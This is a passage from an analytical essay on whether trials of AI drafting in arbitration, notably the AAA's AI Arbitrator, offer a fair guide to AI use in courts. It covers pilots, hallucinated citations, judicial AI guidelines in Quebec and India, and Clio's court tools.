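| Los Angeles County | Research, summaries, help with tentative rulings | 2 and 4 |
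| Riverside County | Research memos | 2 or 3 |
| Superior Court of Québec, 2025 pilot | Research, translation, draft judgments | 1, 2 and 4 |

These are small trials. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court told CalMatters that staff test the tool on motions judges have already decided, and that the court is months or years from adopting it. The court's contract does permit tests on live cases. The AAA has gone further by making the AI's draft a formal step in real disputes. None of the three courts lets AI decide cases alone, which Arbitrus.ai was meant to do. Arbitration is therefore ahead on binding decisions that start from an AI draft, but not on research, summaries or experiments with drafting.

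### Mistakes that anyone could read

Some judges have made the same mistake as the Quebec arbitrator. In 2025, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings that contained serious AI errors, and a US Senate inquiry followed. In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) treats AI as a possible explanation, while the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee, in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026), states as fact that AI was the cause.

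Chambers describes a case in India in which a trial court relied on precedents that AI had made up. On 2 July 2026 India's Supreme Court condemned two company law tribunals for treating hallucinated material "as if it were a precedent", according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*.

These cases came to light because outsiders can read a judgment and look up its citations, so they don't show that judges use AI less carefully than arbitrators. The researcher Damien Charlotin has listed nearly 90 cases with AI mistakes in California's state and federal courts since August 2024, but nobody could compile a similar list for arbitration. Lawyers or people representing themselves made most of the mistakes on his list.

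Courts can also correct such mistakes more easily. The two federal judges withdrew their own rulings, but an arbitrator usually cannot reopen a decision after signing it. Osman, the Montreal care provider, therefore had to sue to have the award in its case set aside.

### The limits judges have set for themselves

Quebec's courts announced joint guidelines on 4 September 2026. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do some administrative work, and to find information in specified sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome, or draft the parts of a decision that do these things. The guidelines therefore permit level 1 and some of level 2 and rule out the rest. In the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the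 four chief judges said that generative AI must not do the judging, even in part.

The ban on drafting reasons is hard to reconcile with the Superior Court's pilot, which covered draft judgments. The courts had no approved, secure tool of their own in September 2026, and they wrote the guidelines particularly for the period before they have one, so they may relax some of the rules later. But they banned drafting reasons mainly because they consider judging an intrinsically human function, and a better tool would not change that.

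Quebec's judicial AI guidelines name several permitted tasks and call for judges to verify the output. Dmitry Shniger, a lawyer, was therefore a little unfair when he complained that they list prohibitions without explaining how to use AI properly (Canadian Lawyer, *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do*, 2026). A bigger gap is that judges do not have to disclose their use of AI. As Lee points out, a losing party's only reliable clue that a judge used it is a citation that does not check out, much as in arbitration.

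Rules for judges also do little if someone else, such as a law clerk, writes the first draft. When Canadian Lawyer surveyed Canadian courts in June 2026, only three said they had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI.

The Indian Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in courts on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 20 June. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* reports that they would apply to every level of court, and to tribunals and statutory commissions that decide cases. Courts could use AI for scheduling, transcription and translation under human oversight. According to the summary in DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026*, AI could not "independently determine" outcomes, findings of fact or law, or sentences.

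The word "independently" appears to allow a tool to propose a finding for a judge to review, which Quebec's guidelines forbid. The Indian draft goes further on enforcement than California's new law for arbitrators because it also covers remedies when a prohibited use causes harm, according to Conventus Law.

Such limits weaken the fifth premise no matter how good the software becomes. A Quebec judge who followed the guidelines could not use even a perfect draft from the AI Arbitrator.

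### Why the same software could do worse in court

Broyde and Mei expect lessons to carry over to courts because arbitrators now work much as judges do. That is true of large arbitrations, but the AAA is testing its AI Arbitrator on the cases that least resemble court proceedings, since they have no hearing and neither side demands documents from the other.

The parties are different too, because both sides volunteered. Suppose the software is right in 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. Among businesses that opt in, 90% of the cases are easy, but in a court that must take whatever people file, only half are. The overall accuracy is the average for the two kinds of case, weighted by how common each is:

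Arbitration: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

Court: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

The error rate has nearly doubled, from 6.5% to 12.5%, even though the software is the same. A court could make this calculation if the AAA published its results by type of case instead of as one average. It could not do so for types on which the AAA never tested the software, because a trial on building disputes provides no error rate for child custody or criminal sentencing.

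Six differences between the settings affect how a court should read a good result from arbitration:

| Difference | Would the arbitration result overstate or understate performance in court? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers or compelled parties | Overstate | Volunteers probably bring easier disputes and accept the outcome more readily |
| Chosen or assigned decision-makers | Probably overstate | The AAA picks arbitrators it has trained for the task, while a court may assign any judge |
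| Private awards or precedent | Overstate | An award can reach the right result and state the rule badly |
| Narrow or wide range of cases | Overstate for harder cases, unknown for untested types | The trial leaves out most of what courts decide |
| Little or full appeal | Understate | A higher court can correct some of the errors |
| Constitutional duties | Neither | Accuracy does not settle whether a court may use the tool |

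Results from arbitration would be a better guide to small claims courts than to courts where precedent matters more. Suppose an AI draft correctly excuses a roofer for missing a seven-day deadline, but explains that a phone call always counts as written notice. The mistake does harm only if other judges follow it, and small claims rulings have little influence on later cases.

The right to appeal lets courts correct more of their mistakes. If eight out of 100 decisions are wrong in each setting, all eight will normally stand in arbitration. In court, the losing parties might appeal three of them successfully, leaving five. But the court could still look worse to the public, because the three mistakes corrected on appeal would be on record and the arbitrators' eight would not.

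Courts also owe people duties that two businesses in arbitration can largely define by agreement. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees anyone charged with an offence a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. Lee connects that guarantee with an earlier case, *Cojocaru*, in which a trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions into the judgment. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying invalidates a judgment only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not thought about the issues and decided them independently.

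Lee expects that a judgment written with AI assistance would probably fail this test. That seems too sweeping, because courts presume that judges have done their job. The presumption should also protect a judge who studied the file and formed a view before using an AI draft, though it would not protect one who signed the draft unread. Either way, a thousand accurate awards in building disputes would not help a court decide whether a criminal defendant had an independent judge.

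### What does carry over

Tests of a single task carry over to courts better than tests of whole decisions. Finding a roofer's phone call among 300 messages is the same task whether an arbitrator or a judge needs it. An arbitral institution could take 1,000 files with known facts and measure how often the software finds those facts. A court with similar files could use that figure, because it doesn't depend on who volunteered or whether anyone could appeal.

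Methods for catching errors carry over too. Learned Hand checks every sentence of a draft order against the sources it cites, so a judge can see where each statement comes from. An arbitrator could use the same check. It would have exposed the invented authorities in the Quebec award, though it would not have shown whether the arbitrator's conclusion was right.

The same is true of screen design and the order of steps. If arbitrators catch more errors when they record a provisional view before seeing the software's draft, judges may well too, and a court could test that cheaply. A court could also copy the AAA's practice of letting both sides correct the summaries.

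The AAA can learn from California's courts in return. A party who receives a tentative ruling there can point out that the judge misunderstood the surveyor's report. Parties who use the AI Arbitrator can't do this because they never see the draft award.

A tool's failures in arbitration are also a more reliable guide to its performance in court than its successes are. If software misreads late-notice clauses in complete files from two cooperative businesses, a judge has no reason to trust it with the same clauses when one party is absent and half the exhibits are missing. Arbitration could therefore help courts rule out weak tools, provided that arbitral institutions published the tools' failures.

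### From the AAA to Clio

People have moved from arbitration to the courts before there is much evidence that the lessons carry over. Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president, left in October 2026 to lead the courts business of Clio, a legal software company. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* gives her title as general manager of judiciary. She had been chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court before joining the AAA, so she knows both markets well.

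Clio bought Learned Hand in September. On 7 December, Clio launched Clio Bench, a platform built on Learned Hand that assembles motion papers and exhibits, links citations to the case materials and flags doubtful authorities or quotations. Judges and court staff in Los Angeles are testing it, according to Robert (2026) in *Clio's new AI platform aims to ease burden on judges, court staff*.

McCormack's move only weakly supports the fifth premise. She can bring what she learned at the AAA about training decision-makers and winning over sceptical lawyers, but the product she now sells came from a company that designed its tools for courts. There is no sign that the Los Angeles court chose the product because of results from the AI Arbitrator, which had produced almost no results when the court's trial began.

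McCormack says Clio Bench "doesn't get involved in the judgment part", a description that fits assembling papers and checking citations better than it fits drafting. Robert reports that Learned Hand's functions are available on the new platform, and judges in Los Angeles were already using it to help write tentative rulings. Judge Sheehan, who annulled the Quebec award, considered writing the reasons part of deciding.

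Clio also sells software to the lawyers who appear before these judges. More than 400,000 legal professionals use its platform, according to Legal Futures' *Clio recruits former Chief Justice Bridget Mary McCormack* (2026). If the lawyers' tools and the judge's tool worked similarly, a lawyer could learn which arguments the judge's summary was likely to emphasise. The AAA's Resolution Simulator creates a similar problem. McCormack's new job includes selling to dispute resolution organisations, so a tool Clio developed for courts may end up in arbitration.

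### Whether public tribunals are the better place to test

Some differences between arbitration and court suggest that AI should be tried in courts first. Courts receive disputes from people who did not choose to be there, so their files give a more realistic picture of the work. Appeals partly check whether the decisions were right, and outsiders can find out what the court is doing.

Reporters can use public records requests to learn how courts use AI, but they have no comparable right to see the AAA's agreements with McKinsey or OpenAI. CalMatters used such requests to obtain documents about the courts' AI tools, including emails in which Klapper proposed starting with one common civil motion and expanding quickly. It also learned that the Los Angeles contract covers motions to exclude evidence and to challenge convictions in criminal cases. Some of the Los Angeles court's judges first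 heard about the contract at a presentation in March.

But public courts can also be secretive about their use of AI. Both California courts refused to say whether the parties knew about the tests. Their policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge who rewrote one paragraph of an AI draft would not have to disclose using AI. By May 2026 Learned Hand had not published the results of its tests for accuracy and bias. The Los Angeles court plans to review the tool every quarter, but did not tell CalMatters how.

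The stronger argument for starting in arbitration is that a failed test of AI in court could hurt people who never agreed to it. One Los Angeles judge feared that colleagues would "get stuck to that initial analysis" if AI drafted decisions on prisoners' claims of racial bias. The court says it has not started using AI this way, though the contract allows it. If the AI Arbitrator wrongly costs the roofer $6,000, he at least agreed to that risk and cannot go to prison as a result.

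That argument applies only to live cases. A court can run software on closed files without affecting anyone, as the Los Angeles court says it is doing, and courts have a far wider range of files than the AAA. Courts also produced the most useful experiments on AI help for people who decide cases, which involved debt judgments in Los Angeles and trial judges in Pakistan. Closed court files are therefore the better place to start measuring accuracy, as long as the court publishes the results.

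For live cases, it makes sense to begin with small sums and willing parties, but this doesn't require arbitration. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body, resolves small claims online and publishes its decisions. A tribunal like this could offer an AI draft with human review when both parties wanted one. The volunteers would probably still bring easier cases than most, but other people could check the published decisions for mistakes.
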